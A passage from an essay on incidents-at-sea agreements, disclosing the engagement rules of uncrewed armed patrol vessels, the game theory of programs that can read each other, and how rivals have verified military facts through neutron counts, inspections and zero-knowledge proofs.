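The channel also kept working when relations were poor. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and two weeks later the Americans were in Moscow for the review. Winkler recounts this in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* and quotes Navy Secretary John Lehman, who said in 1983 that the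 Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them. The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

Keeping the reviews private helped. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, Winkler describes a rubber stamp that the US Navy used to mark review papers for American and Soviet eyes only. At one review in the 1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished.

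INCSEA did not prevent the Black Sea bumping of 12 February 1988, in which two Soviet frigates deliberately struck the American warships *Caron* and *Yorktown* off Crimea. The American ships had entered waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass through. INCSEA arguably did not apply, because it covers only the high seas. It would probably not have helped anyway, because the collisions arose from the Soviet government's objection to the American ships being there at all, not from a misjudgment by the Soviet captains. The dispute ended in September 1989, when the Soviet Union dropped its demand for permission and joined the United States in declaring that all warships have a right of innocent passage.

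### The American and Chinese versions

The United States and China have a similar unresolved dispute. China claims the right to forbid foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States regards those waters as open to all navies. The two countries have nevertheless adopted most of INCSEA's mechanisms, one at a time.

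The US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 set up regular talks but contained no detailed rules for encounters. American delegations wanted to discuss how to keep ships apart, while the Chinese used the meetings for wider political disputes, according to the National Defense University study. In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a voluntary handbook of safety procedures. A draft that Reuters obtained included coloured flares and a list of English phrases, according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*. A US-China memorandum that November added rules for ships, including one against aiming guns or fire-control radars, and a 2015 supplement added rules for aircraft.

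Dangerous encounters continued. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of the USS *Decatur* near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. ISEAS (2018), a research institute in Singapore, questioned the value of CUES if navies ignored it in the tense situations it was written for. China and the Philippines both endorsed the code too, yet Shidore (2025) found a dramatic increase in incidents at sea from the third quarter of 2023, as the two countries confronted each other over disputed reefs and shoals. Many of the Chinese vessels involved do not belong to the navy. On one day in September 2024, 207 Chinese naval, coast guard and militia vessels were in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, according to The Diplomat's *The State of the South China Sea* (2025).

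Redden and Saunders argued in 2012 that the existing rules were already clear enough to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. In their view, China broke them selectively because the risk of a collision helped discourage American surveillance. Moscow had signed INCSEA when the Soviet and American navies were spying on each other worldwide and both feared escalation, whereas China gained little from surveillance rights that it could not yet use off American shores. Winkler adds that the United States and China now tend to learn of each other's complaints from social media, so a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit to bad flying the way a Soviet admiral did.

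Beijing has also repeatedly broken off military contacts in protest, usually over Taiwan. In November 2023, President Xi agreed to restore them. The maritime talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, and the two militaries met again in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November.

### Should the two countries sign an INCSEA of their own?

Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who worked at the Pentagon during the negotiation of the 1998 agreement, opposed an INCSEA with China. He argued that it would treat China's navy as an equal, a status it had not earned, and would cast the relationship in Cold War terms. He also argued that it would not cover civilian agencies or the fishing and cargo vessels behind most of the recent harassment. The two governments disagreed about the law of the sea, and he expected Beijing to use the negotiations to extract concessions on surveillance. He wrote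 that China broke the agreements it already had, and that the ordinary collision regulations were sufficient for a navy that chose to obey them.

The argument about status is weaker now than when Pedrozo wrote. Pedrozo counted eleven American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones, but China now has three carriers and more warships than the United States. Winkler answers another objection by noting that INCSEA was an agreement between two governments, while the US-China texts bind only the defence ministries. An agreement between governments might be harder for Beijing to suspend, and it could in principle extend to the coast guard. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* argues that negotiating a binding text would force the two sides to confront their different interpretations of the law.

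Pedrozo's doubts about motive are harder to answer. The 2014 memorandum tested them to some extent, since it gave the United States and China many of INCSEA's rules and close encounters continued. The rules may still have helped, but nobody has published a count of the encounters that went smoothly because of them. Such rules work best against mistakes, though, and several of the worst encounters appear to have resulted from deliberate policy.

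### Does a drone count as an aircraft, or a boat as a ship?

Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, argues that the Russian pilot who dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper and flew in front of it in March 2023 would have violated INCSEA if the drone had been crewed. The British agreement of 1986, which closely follows the American one, excludes drones by defining aircraft as "all military manned" craft. Even for a crewed aircraft, the case would rest on a general duty to approach with the "greatest caution and prudence", because the specific ban on dropping objects protects only ships.

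Uncrewed boats have the same difficulty. Under the British text, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The definition of auxiliaries, the navy's support ships, has no crew requirement, so a government might bring an uncrewed vessel under the rules by flying the auxiliary flag on it. No navy is known to have relied on this legal argument.

A small change in wording can extend these agreements to uncrewed aircraft. In May 2021 Britain and Russia signed a protocol that removes the word "manned" from their agreement's definition of aircraft, though it leaves the definition of a warship unchanged. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of Amendments to the Agreement* (2021) also bans deliberate jamming of the other side's communications and requires ships to make radio contact when they come within about 3.7 kilometres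 of each other by day, or 5.6 at night. The protocol was not in force when Britain published it that June. The British parliament finished its scrutiny in July, seven months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but both governments still had to confirm that they had completed their internal procedures.

Shugart finds that CUES excludes uncrewed warships and that the 2014 US-China memorandum appears to as well. For example, the memorandum discourages shining a laser at the other side's personnel but has no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. The 2015 rules for aircraft are ambiguous when one or both aircraft have no pilot.

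The international collision regulations apply more widely, to "all vessels upon the high seas", as reproduced in Maritime SA's *International regulations for the prevention of collision at sea (1972)*, and make no exception for vessels without a crew. Lawyers still disagree about which small craft are vessels. In *What's in a name?*, a presentation on the Black Sea drone attacks, the Royal Navy lawyer Tuckett considers whether such craft might instead be equipment or weapons. The regulations are also written for vessels with people aboard. They require a lookout "by sight and hearing", and Shugart lists lights, sound signals, distress signals and the responsibility of remote operators among the points that need amending.

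The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. Under its 2025 timetable, a voluntary version was due in May 2026 and a mandatory one would take effect in 2032. The code is for commercial cargo ships, so it would not govern a naval patrol boat. It may still influence what sailors expect of any vessel with nobody on the bridge.

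### The patrol vessel's three rules

No existing text contains anything like the patrol vessel's 500-metre limit. INCSEA requires ships to stay "well clear" but gives no distance. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances, but the Americans refused and agreed only to have a committee study whether they were workable. Moss (2018), writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that the issue was still unresolved 45 years later. Pedrozo opposes any stand-off distance with China because he expects Beijing to start with a modest one and eventually exclude American surveillance altogether. Moss thinks it may be time for fixed distances between aircraft and ships. Radar and satellite navigation make such distances easy to measure, and having them would spare a captain from guessing whether a jet approaching at 500 knots is about to attack.

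A unilateral declaration avoids most of Pedrozo's objection. The patrol vessel's owner would limit its own vessel and ask nothing of the rival, so neither government would have to concede a right. For a single encounter, the vessel could use the existing British-Soviet signal table, in which RT7 followed by a 5 would announce an approach to 500 metres. The vessel would need equipment to send the signal, and the rival would have to accept a signal from a ship with no captain aboard.

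The promise to fire only if fired upon also goes beyond the existing agreements, none of which regulates when a ship may shoot. INCSEA restricts aiming weapons but not firing them. If its rules did cover the patrol vessel, an automatic gun mount that turned to follow every passing ship could be committing a forbidden mock attack each time, even if it was programmed never to fire first. The promise is also stricter than American practice for crewed ships. Moss notes that US rules of engagement oblige a commander to defend the ship against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent", which can mean firing first.

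No text requires a vessel to leave the area when it loses its control link. The closest provisions concern interference that might have broken the link. Under a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, a side that detects harmful interference with its command networks may notify the other, which must stop the interference if it finds that it is responsible. The British-Russian protocol would ban deliberate jamming. Neither covers what the vessel should do once it is cut off, or how it should alert nearby ships. The British-Soviet table has signals for broken steering and stopped engines, but none for a lost control link.

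## Why do states hide their engagement rules, and which could they afford to reveal?

INCSEA let each navy keep its orders about opening fire secret, and navies still guard them closely, because a rival that knew them would know what it could do without being fired on. Suppose the rival knows that the armed patrol vessel returns fire only after detecting two shots from the same bearing within five seconds. A rival boat can then fire one shot every six seconds and damage the vessel without the vessel firing back.

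Knowing the rule also helps a rival that wants the vessel to shoot. The rival could mount flashing lights and a loudspeaker playing recorded gunfire on a boat full of fishermen, film the vessel firing at them, and publish the film as proof of aggression. The owner would have to answer that the program had obeyed its rule, which would be a weak defence.

Decoys work in a similar way. In June 1982, Israel flew drones toward Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the drones, which revealed the batteries' positions and used up missiles. Israel then destroyed most of the batteries within hours. Those crews were human, but fixed software is easier to exploit because it responds the same way every time, on every vessel that runs it, whereas a captain would become suspicious of a shot arriving every six seconds.

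The obvious way to learn a secret rule is to trigger it. During the Cold War, American aircraft flew toward Soviet borders to make the air defences switch on their radars, then recorded the signals. Soviet fighters shot several of them down. Secrecy therefore causes some of the dangerous encounters that disclosure is supposed to prevent, and drones make probing less risky for the side doing it because they carry no crew. Probing can't reveal everything, however, since militaries keep some radar and weapon settings in reserve for war.

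### A deterrent that nobody announced

A threat can deter only those who know about it, yet the Soviet Union kept secret Perimeter, a semi-automatic nuclear retaliation system that entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

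The Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate for an American strike on the Soviet leadership. The American public learned about it only in 1993, when the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair described it in *The New York Times*. Until then, it could do little to deter such a strike.

Moscow had some reasons to keep the system secret. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later explained that it was also meant to calm the Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on a warning that might be false if they knew retaliation was assured. Only the leaders had to know about the system for this to work. American planners would also have learned from a full description which bunkers, rockets and radio links to destroy first.

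Moscow could have announced that its Perimeter system would ensure retaliation even if Soviet leaders were dead, while keeping the bunkers and sensors secret. That would have strengthened deterrence and reduced the danger of somebody triggering the system by accident. In a limited nuclear war, an American attack on Soviet communications could have helped meet Perimeter's conditions for retaliation without anybody in Washington knowing those conditions existed.

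### Warnings that navies do publish

In May 2020 the US Navy publicly advised all vessels in the Gulf and nearby waters to stay at least 100 metres from its ships. It warned that armed vessels coming closer "may be interpreted as a threat" and face "lawful defensive measures", according to Seapower's *Navy Issues 100-Meter Standoff Warning in Central Command AOR*. In April, Iranian boats had manoeuvred around the destroyer *Paul Hamilton* and other American ships, and President Trump had then threatened to fire on any that harassed the Navy. A Pentagon spokesperson, quoted by Crisis Group (2020), called the new distance a "bright-line rule" that would leave less room for claims of confusion.

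The limit was less firm than that. *US Tells Gulf Mariners to Stay Clear of Its Warships* (Stewart and Ali, 2020) reports that, according to an American official, the notice did not change the rules of engagement. The word "may" also left every captain free to hold fire at 50 metres or to shoot at 150. The Navy had told Iran which conduct was risky, but not what would make an American ship fire.

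On 26 April 2021, three armed Iranian speedboats came within 62 metres of the US patrol ship *Firebolt* and a Coast Guard vessel. The Americans warned them by radio and loudhailer, but the boats kept manoeuvring at close range, and *Firebolt* fired warning shots. The boats then moved away, according to PBS's *U.S. Navy fires warning shots in new tense encounter with Iran*. Fabey (2021), writing for the defence publication Janes, reported that Iran appeared to have resumed harassing American ships after a pause of about a year. The pause would therefore have begun around the time of Trump's threat, a month before the notice, so the notice cannot fully explain it and may not have contributed at all.

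The 2021 encounter ended safely because *Firebolt*'s crew had several steps to take between a crossed line and a lethal shot. An autonomous vessel could follow the same steps, but its owner would have to program each one. A captain can interpret the word "may" in a rule, but fixed software needs a definite condition in its place, which gives the owner an exact threshold to hide.

A more recent American notice has no firing threshold. *Blockade Enforcement* (2026), an advisory to shipping from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), covers the US blockade of Iran's ports. Ships must listen on a particular radio channel, follow directions from American forces, and be ready to stop and show their papers. The advisory does not specify what will happen to a ship that refuses, although American forces have fired on a merchant vessel trying to get past the blockade, as The Maritime Executive's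 *U.S. Forces Strike Another Iran-Linked Tanker in Strait of Hormuz* reported. States are evidently much more willing to publish what they want others to do than what they themselves will do in response.

### What an inspector sees besides the rule

Neither notice came with any proof. A state that wants to be believed may have to let its rival check its claims, but inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no banned missiles can also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

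Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. The first state pays *k* to attempt to arm and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, it is better off by *G* than if the monitor had caught and punished it. If it keeps its promise, the monitor rewards it with concessions worth up to *S*. The monitor detects a failed attempt with probability τ, and a successful one soon becomes obvious. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the state will keep its promise if

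[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 10 for *S*, 30 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the expected gain from cheating is 5 and the expected loss is 2 + 8τ. The monitor therefore needs at least a 37.5% chance of detecting an attempt.

That is the minimum transparency for a deal. There is also a maximum, because a monitor with too much access learns enough to gain more from attacking than from keeping the agreement. If that maximum is 30% in this example, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if access revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

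They find this trade-off in cases decades apart. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and if France had found out, it might have stopped trusting British promises of protection. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had shut down its weapons programs by 1996. The office that had hidden those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him.

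Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, and other obstacles also hindered agreement. The Iraqi case is still strong evidence, because participants in captured recordings of Saddam's meetings discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

For the patrol vessel, the trade-off is mild for the distance rule, because a rival can check it with its own radar. It is severe for the firing rule, because an inspector checking the fire-control software would probably also see how the vessel tells a warship from a freighter and how it could be fooled. Revealing an engagement rule can also be dangerous even if nobody asks for proof. Most arms control lacks this problem, since a state with no banned missiles loses nothing by saying so.

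A neutral inspector who reports only a verdict would let a state prove compliance while revealing less to its rival, but the CIA infiltrated the teams that inspected Iraq, so a state has reason to fear that its rival will do the same. Better technology can also expose more secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that in agreements on AI training, software that is better at detecting violations is also better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records. A log proving that the patrol vessel never came within 500 metres of a warship would also show where it patrols and how often it breaks down, and the rival could analyse the log again in five years with better tools. Daley therefore wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what the monitor collected. The next section describes some attempts at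 this, including proofs that reveal nothing beyond the fact being proved.

### Putting a price on disclosure

A navy deciding whether to reveal a rule can compare the accident losses it would avoid in a year with the cost of the exploitation it would invite. Revealing the rule is worthwhile if

*N* × (*p* − *p′*) × *L* > *q* × *H*

Here *N* is the number of close meetings, *p* is the chance that a meeting becomes an unintended clash while the rule is secret, and *p′* is that chance once the rival knows the rule. *L* is the average loss from a clash. On the right, *q* is the number of extra times a year the rival exploits the rule because of the disclosure, and *H* is the average harm each time. If a rival could exploit the rule in several ways, the navy calculates *qH* for each and adds the results.

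Suppose the patrol vessel and others of its type have 200 close meetings a year with the rival's ships, one in 1,000 of these meetings leads to an unintended clash, and a clash costs $500 million on average. The expected loss is then $100 million a year. The figures below are invented too.

| What the navy reveals | Accident loss avoided ($ million a year) | Cost of exploitation ($ million a year) | Balance |
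|---|---|---|---|
| Never closer than 500 metres to a crewed warship | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Turns away at 900 metres once radar and camera agree | 32 | 50 | −18 |
| Never fires first | 25 | 12 | +13 |
| Returns fire after two shots from the same bearing within five seconds | 27 | 112 | −85 |
| Leaves after ten minutes without a control link | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Leaves within six hours of losing its control link | 4 | 1 | +3 |

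Revealing even the outer limits gives a rival something to exploit. A rival that knows the vessel must keep 500 metres from crewed warships can drive it away by sailing one at it. The table includes an assumed 20 more of these incidents a year, at $500,000 each. A promise never to fire first makes it safer for a rival to board the vessel and tow it away. This risk appears in the table as a 20% chance each year of losing $60 million.

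Revealing the exact thresholds adds further expected costs. If the rival knows that the vessel turns away only when its radar and camera agree, it can blind the camera and stage a collision. A 10% yearly chance of an incident costing $400 million adds $40 million a year to the expected cost. If the rival also knows the exact firing rule, it could design an attack that disables much of the fleet without drawing fire, and a 5% chance of losing $2 billion adds another $100 million.

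Revealing the exact thresholds brings almost no benefit. An officer on watch who knows that the vessel will stay at least 500 metres away gains little from learning that it actually turns at 900. In this example, revealing the exact distance rule as well as the limit prevents another $2 million in accident losses, so it would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a staged collision were below 0.5%.

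The lost-link rule is the difficult one to disclose, because a rival with a jammer would learn from the declared version that ten minutes of jamming will clear the area. A looser promise to leave within six hours reveals less and is still true of a vessel that leaves after ten minutes. However, a rival that jams the vessel once and watches will discover the real figure. In general, disclosing a secret that the rival can easily learn by watching adds little to *q*, which counts only the extra exploitation that disclosure allows.

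A small chance of war changes the results. If one clash in 1,000 led to a war costing $5 trillion, the average loss from a clash would rise to $5.5 billion, and every disclosure in the table would be worthwhile. For distance and firing, the outer limits would still do better than the exact thresholds, with balances of $320 million against $302 million and $263 million against $185 million. For the lost link, the exact ten-minute rule would come out slightly ahead of the looser promise, at $45 million against $43 million. (This leaves out the chance that a staged incident also leads to war, which would count against the thresholds.)

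All of this depends on a gap between the declared limit and the real trigger. If the vessel turned away at exactly 500 metres, publishing that limit would also reveal the trigger. A navy that wants to declare outer limits has to build in a margin first and accept that its vessels will sometimes hold back unnecessarily.

### If the two programs could read each other

Game theorists have studied the opposite extreme, where each side's program can read the other's in full. Suppose two navies must each decide whether their uncrewed vessels hold back or push forward in disputed water. Each cell shows navy A's payoff first and navy B's second.

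| | B holds back | B pushes forward |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A pushes forward | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A gains one point by pushing forward whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore push forward and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. A computer runs both programs, and each can compare its own text with the other's. Suppose both navies submit this program: "If the other program is identical to mine, hold back; otherwise, push forward." The texts match, so both hold back and each gets 3. If navy B submits anything else, A's program pushes forward and B gets at most 1. Neither navy can do better by switching programs, even though they play only once and no court can punish a cheat.

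Tennenholtz proves a more general result. Programs like these can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold it to. In this game that minimum is 1. These outcomes can be unfair. The programs could also sustain one in which B always holds back while A pushes forward half the time, which gives A 3.5 and B 1.5 on average.

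Requiring an exact copy is fragile, since one extra space in the text would end the cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a less fragile program. It occasionally cooperates unconditionally, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same.

Unlike these programs, militaries have secrets to protect. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of two countries bargaining over territory. The second country may be strong or weak, and it also has a vulnerability in one of two places. If it is strong, it wants to prove this to get a better offer, but inspectors would also discover the vulnerability. Suppose the first country gains 4 from a surprise attack on the right place and loses 6 from an attack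 on the wrong one. Without an inspection, it has an even chance of hitting the right place and would lose 1 on average, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it would gain 4 for certain. A strong second country therefore refuses inspection, and if the first country thinks its rival is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes a low offer and they go to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with programs that disclose conditionally. Each program reveals its side's secrets only if the other side's program is committed to disclosing in turn and to acting as agreed, which here means not attacking the weak point. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any efficient outcome, meaning one where no side can do better without another doing worse.

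Rival militaries cannot meet the conditions for either result. In the theory, each side reads the program that the other actually runs, but a navy could show its rival one program and install another. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this obstacle and add that sharing code may expose secrets. They suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the two programs inspect each other inside a sealed system that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. The theory also rules out changing a program after the other side has read it, but navies update theirs all the time. If the program is a trained model, it may not contain any commitment that a rival could read.

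The punishment is a problem too. In the game, punishing by pushing forward takes a couple of points from both navies, but at sea it could start the clash that the programs were meant to prevent. A bug or a misread file would be enough to trigger it. Conditional disclosure may still be useful in negotiations. Two navies could exchange outer limits one at a time, each revealing its next rule only after the other had revealed a matching one, without either program reading the other.

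### Why believe the promise?

A navy that plans to shoot first has a strong reason to declare that it never will. A declaration is therefore weak evidence unless making or breaking it would harm a dishonest navy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reviews the ways states create such consequences. It focuses on how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the same methods apply to a patrol vessel's engagement rules.

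Spending money up front, which theorists call a sunk cost, does little to demonstrate restraint. An aggressive state gains at least as much as a peaceful one from being trusted, so it will spend the money too. A promise that ties a state's hands works better because the state is penalized only if it breaks its word. A public declaration does this by putting the government's reputation at stake. If an aggressive navy values a surprise first shot at 50, its promise not to fire first is credible when breaking it would do 60 worth of damage to the government's reputation, but not when the damage would be only 20. Patell and Guest also consider deposits that a state would forfeit by breaking its promise, and steps that would make the forbidden act impossible. Removing a patrol vessel's gun would make firing impossible, but the owner would no longer have an armed vessel.

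They doubt that reputation would be enough in the case they consider, because a state with overwhelming power might gain so much by breaking its word that no ordinary penalty would stop it. A navy has much less to gain by sending its uncrewed patrol vessel within 300 metres of a warship after promising to stay 500 metres away, and the warship's crew would film it. Reputation may therefore be enough to protect the distance rule in peacetime. It gives a promise not to fire first less protection on the eve of a war, when a surprise attack is worth most.

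Intentions also change. Patell and Guest point out that leaders are replaced and can change their minds, whereas in the standard models of signalling a state is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way. Even a sincere declaration this year is limited evidence of what the next government will do.

Such promises can partly last, as they have on the border between India and China. Agreements from 1996 and 2005 discouraged the use of firearms there. Deadly clashes still occurred in 2020, but the two sides generally avoided using guns, which probably kept the death toll down, according to CNAS (2021). By 2024, CNAS reported, some Indians considered the agreements almost meaningless because both sides regularly violated them.

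Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help by providing new evidence of a state's intentions. The patrol vessel's owner could restate its three rules every year, perhaps at a meeting like INCSEA's annual review. If it declined one year to repeat the promise not to fire first, the rival would have some warning.

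## How have rivals verified military secrets before?

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles, each wanted proof rather than a promise repeated every year. They found ways to let the other side confirm one fact about a weapon or an army while keeping most of the rest secret.

### One warhead or three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. Both travelled on trucks and came from the same plant at Votkinsk, according to The Moscow Times (2012). The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20.

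The two governments agreed to answer the question by counting neutrons, because opening every canister would also have shown the Americans a new missile that the treaty did not limit. Nuclear warheads give off fast neutrons that pass through a canister's wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The neutron count was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of a weapon, according to the Sandia National Laboratories paper *Radiation detection in treaty verification*.

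An American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base in the summer of 1989 to record reference readings, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* recounts. The procedure is set out in a text that both governments signed that December, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*:

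1. The Americans picked two missiles of each type from nine that the Soviets presented. Soviet staff took readings at 57 or more points on a half-metre grid below each canister, and at others above and beside it, while the Americans watched.
2. The Americans then chose one canister of each type, and the Soviets opened it to show that it held the declared missile.
3. On later inspections, the Americans chose up to ten of the grid points and up to four points along the top of a canister, and compared the new readings with those for the SS-25.
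4. A missile passed if every reading was within 50% of the reference. If any reading was further off, the Soviets had to open the canister.
5. Whatever the readings, the Americans chose one canister at each site for the Soviets to open.

If the reference reading at some point were 40, any reading from 20 to 60 would pass. The Americans did learn more than the number of warheads, because both sides kept copies of the reference readings, which give some idea of how strongly an SS-25 warhead emits neutrons. Moscow evidently preferred revealing this to opening every canister.

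The detector could have been a spying device, so the Americans had to bring three. The Soviets bought one and had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to allow the type. They could partly dismantle the others, as long as the Americans were present and could test them afterwards. Between inspections, the detectors stayed in sealed American containers inside a store that neither side could open alone.

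American inspectors also lived at Votkinsk and monitored the factory gate. Under the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (State Department, 1987), they could look inside canisters eight times a year. They could X-ray the others. The memorandum limited the X-ray to an agreed part of the missile. Soviet staff could shield the rest, and they put radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had gone. If the image showed too much, the Americans had to erase it and start again.

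Later inspectors used neutron detectors for the easier task of confirming that an object was not nuclear. American inspectors did this in Russia under the New START treaty of 2010, as described in *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018). UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes a rehearsal of a similar check for an imagined agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases. Proving that a warhead is absent reveals little, because there is no warhead design to protect. By the same logic, a navy could prove that a patrol vessel carries no gun much more easily than it could prove when an armed vessel will fire.

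### Missile test data

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration back to its owner. The START I treaty of 1991 required each side to broadcast all these data, with a few exceptions, and to give the other side recordings and the information needed to interpret them. It also banned encryption and jamming. From the data, the other side could work out how much weight the missile could carry and how many warheads it could release, both of which the treaty limited.

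This disclosure was much less selective than the neutron count because the recordings also revealed much about the missile's performance. New START did not limit payload weight, so neither side needed the data to check compliance. The two countries still exchanged data, but on no more than five launches a year each, and the launching side chose which ones. The exchange was more a gesture of openness than a test, because a state could leave out its most revealing launches. A navy that shared recordings from only a few of its patrol vessel's trials could likewise leave out the embarrassing ones.

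START I also avoided some inspections through its counting rules. Under the text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, an assembled missile in its launch canister counts as one missile, and a canister is presumed to contain a missile, so nobody has to look inside. Two navies could similarly agree to treat every uncrewed vessel as armed and autonomous. They would then not need to verify whether a person or software was steering, but they would learn nothing about how the vessel would behave.

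### Announcing an exercise without revealing the war plan

A large military exercise can look like preparation for an invasion. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states in Europe and North America agreed to announce exercises of 13,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead, giving the purpose, dates, area and forces involved. They had to invite observers if 17,000 or more troops took part. A state that doubted another's announcement could demand an inspection. The other state could not refuse and had to let inspectors in within 36 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and inspectors could not enter restricted sites, ships, vehicles or aircraft. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

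An inspector could therefore confirm an army's location and rough size without learning how it would fight. The equivalent for uncrewed vessels would be to announce how many will operate in an area and when.

The later Vienna Documents lowered the thresholds, eventually to 9,000 troops for advance notice and 13,000 for inviting observers. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just below the observer threshold, while several NATO governments believed the real number was far higher. Exercises called without warning to the troops involved are also exempt from advance notice. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its forces near the border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure could not stop a planned attack, although Russia's silence was some evidence of its intentions.

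### A red light and a green light

These treaties limited missiles, launchers and troops, which are fairly easy to count. An agreement on warheads in storage would require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning anything about its design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, which Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. A sealed instrument measures the warhead in detail, analyses the data automatically and shows the inspector only a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure.

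The instrument can either check the object for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare it with a template, the recorded "fingerprint" of a warhead already known to be genuine. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on an attribute system from 1996 to 2002. As Glaser and colleagues point out, once the sides have agreed on thresholds, the owner knows exactly which ways of cheating will go undetected. If the minimum is two kilograms, an owner can remove all the plutonium above that amount and still pass. Comparing the object with a template would reveal this, but the instrument then has to handle more sensitive data.

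In both cases, each side has to trust the box. The owner fears that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector fears that the green light comes on whatever is measured. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* notes that the owner could make harmless objects appear to be warheads. Building the box together does not fully solve this, because it will probably stay with the owner between inspections. The inspector would want to take it apart after a measurement to look for tampering, but by then it may contain secrets the inspector is not allowed to see.

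### Two bags of marbles

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed using a zero-knowledge proof to avoid recording the secret at all. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that both hold the same number without telling him the number.

Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If they all match, the tenth probably does too, although he does not know how many marbles are in it. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts again.

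Suppose Bob finds 8,214 marbles in each bucket. If the buckets started with equal numbers, the bags must have held equal numbers too, but Bob cannot tell whether Alice added 14 marbles to 8,200 or 64 to 8,150. If her bags were unequal, she would have had to rig a pair of buckets in advance to hide the difference, and Bob would have only a one-in-ten chance of leaving that pair uncounted. Three rounds with fresh buckets would cut her chance of success to one in 1,000.

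### Neutrons instead of marbles

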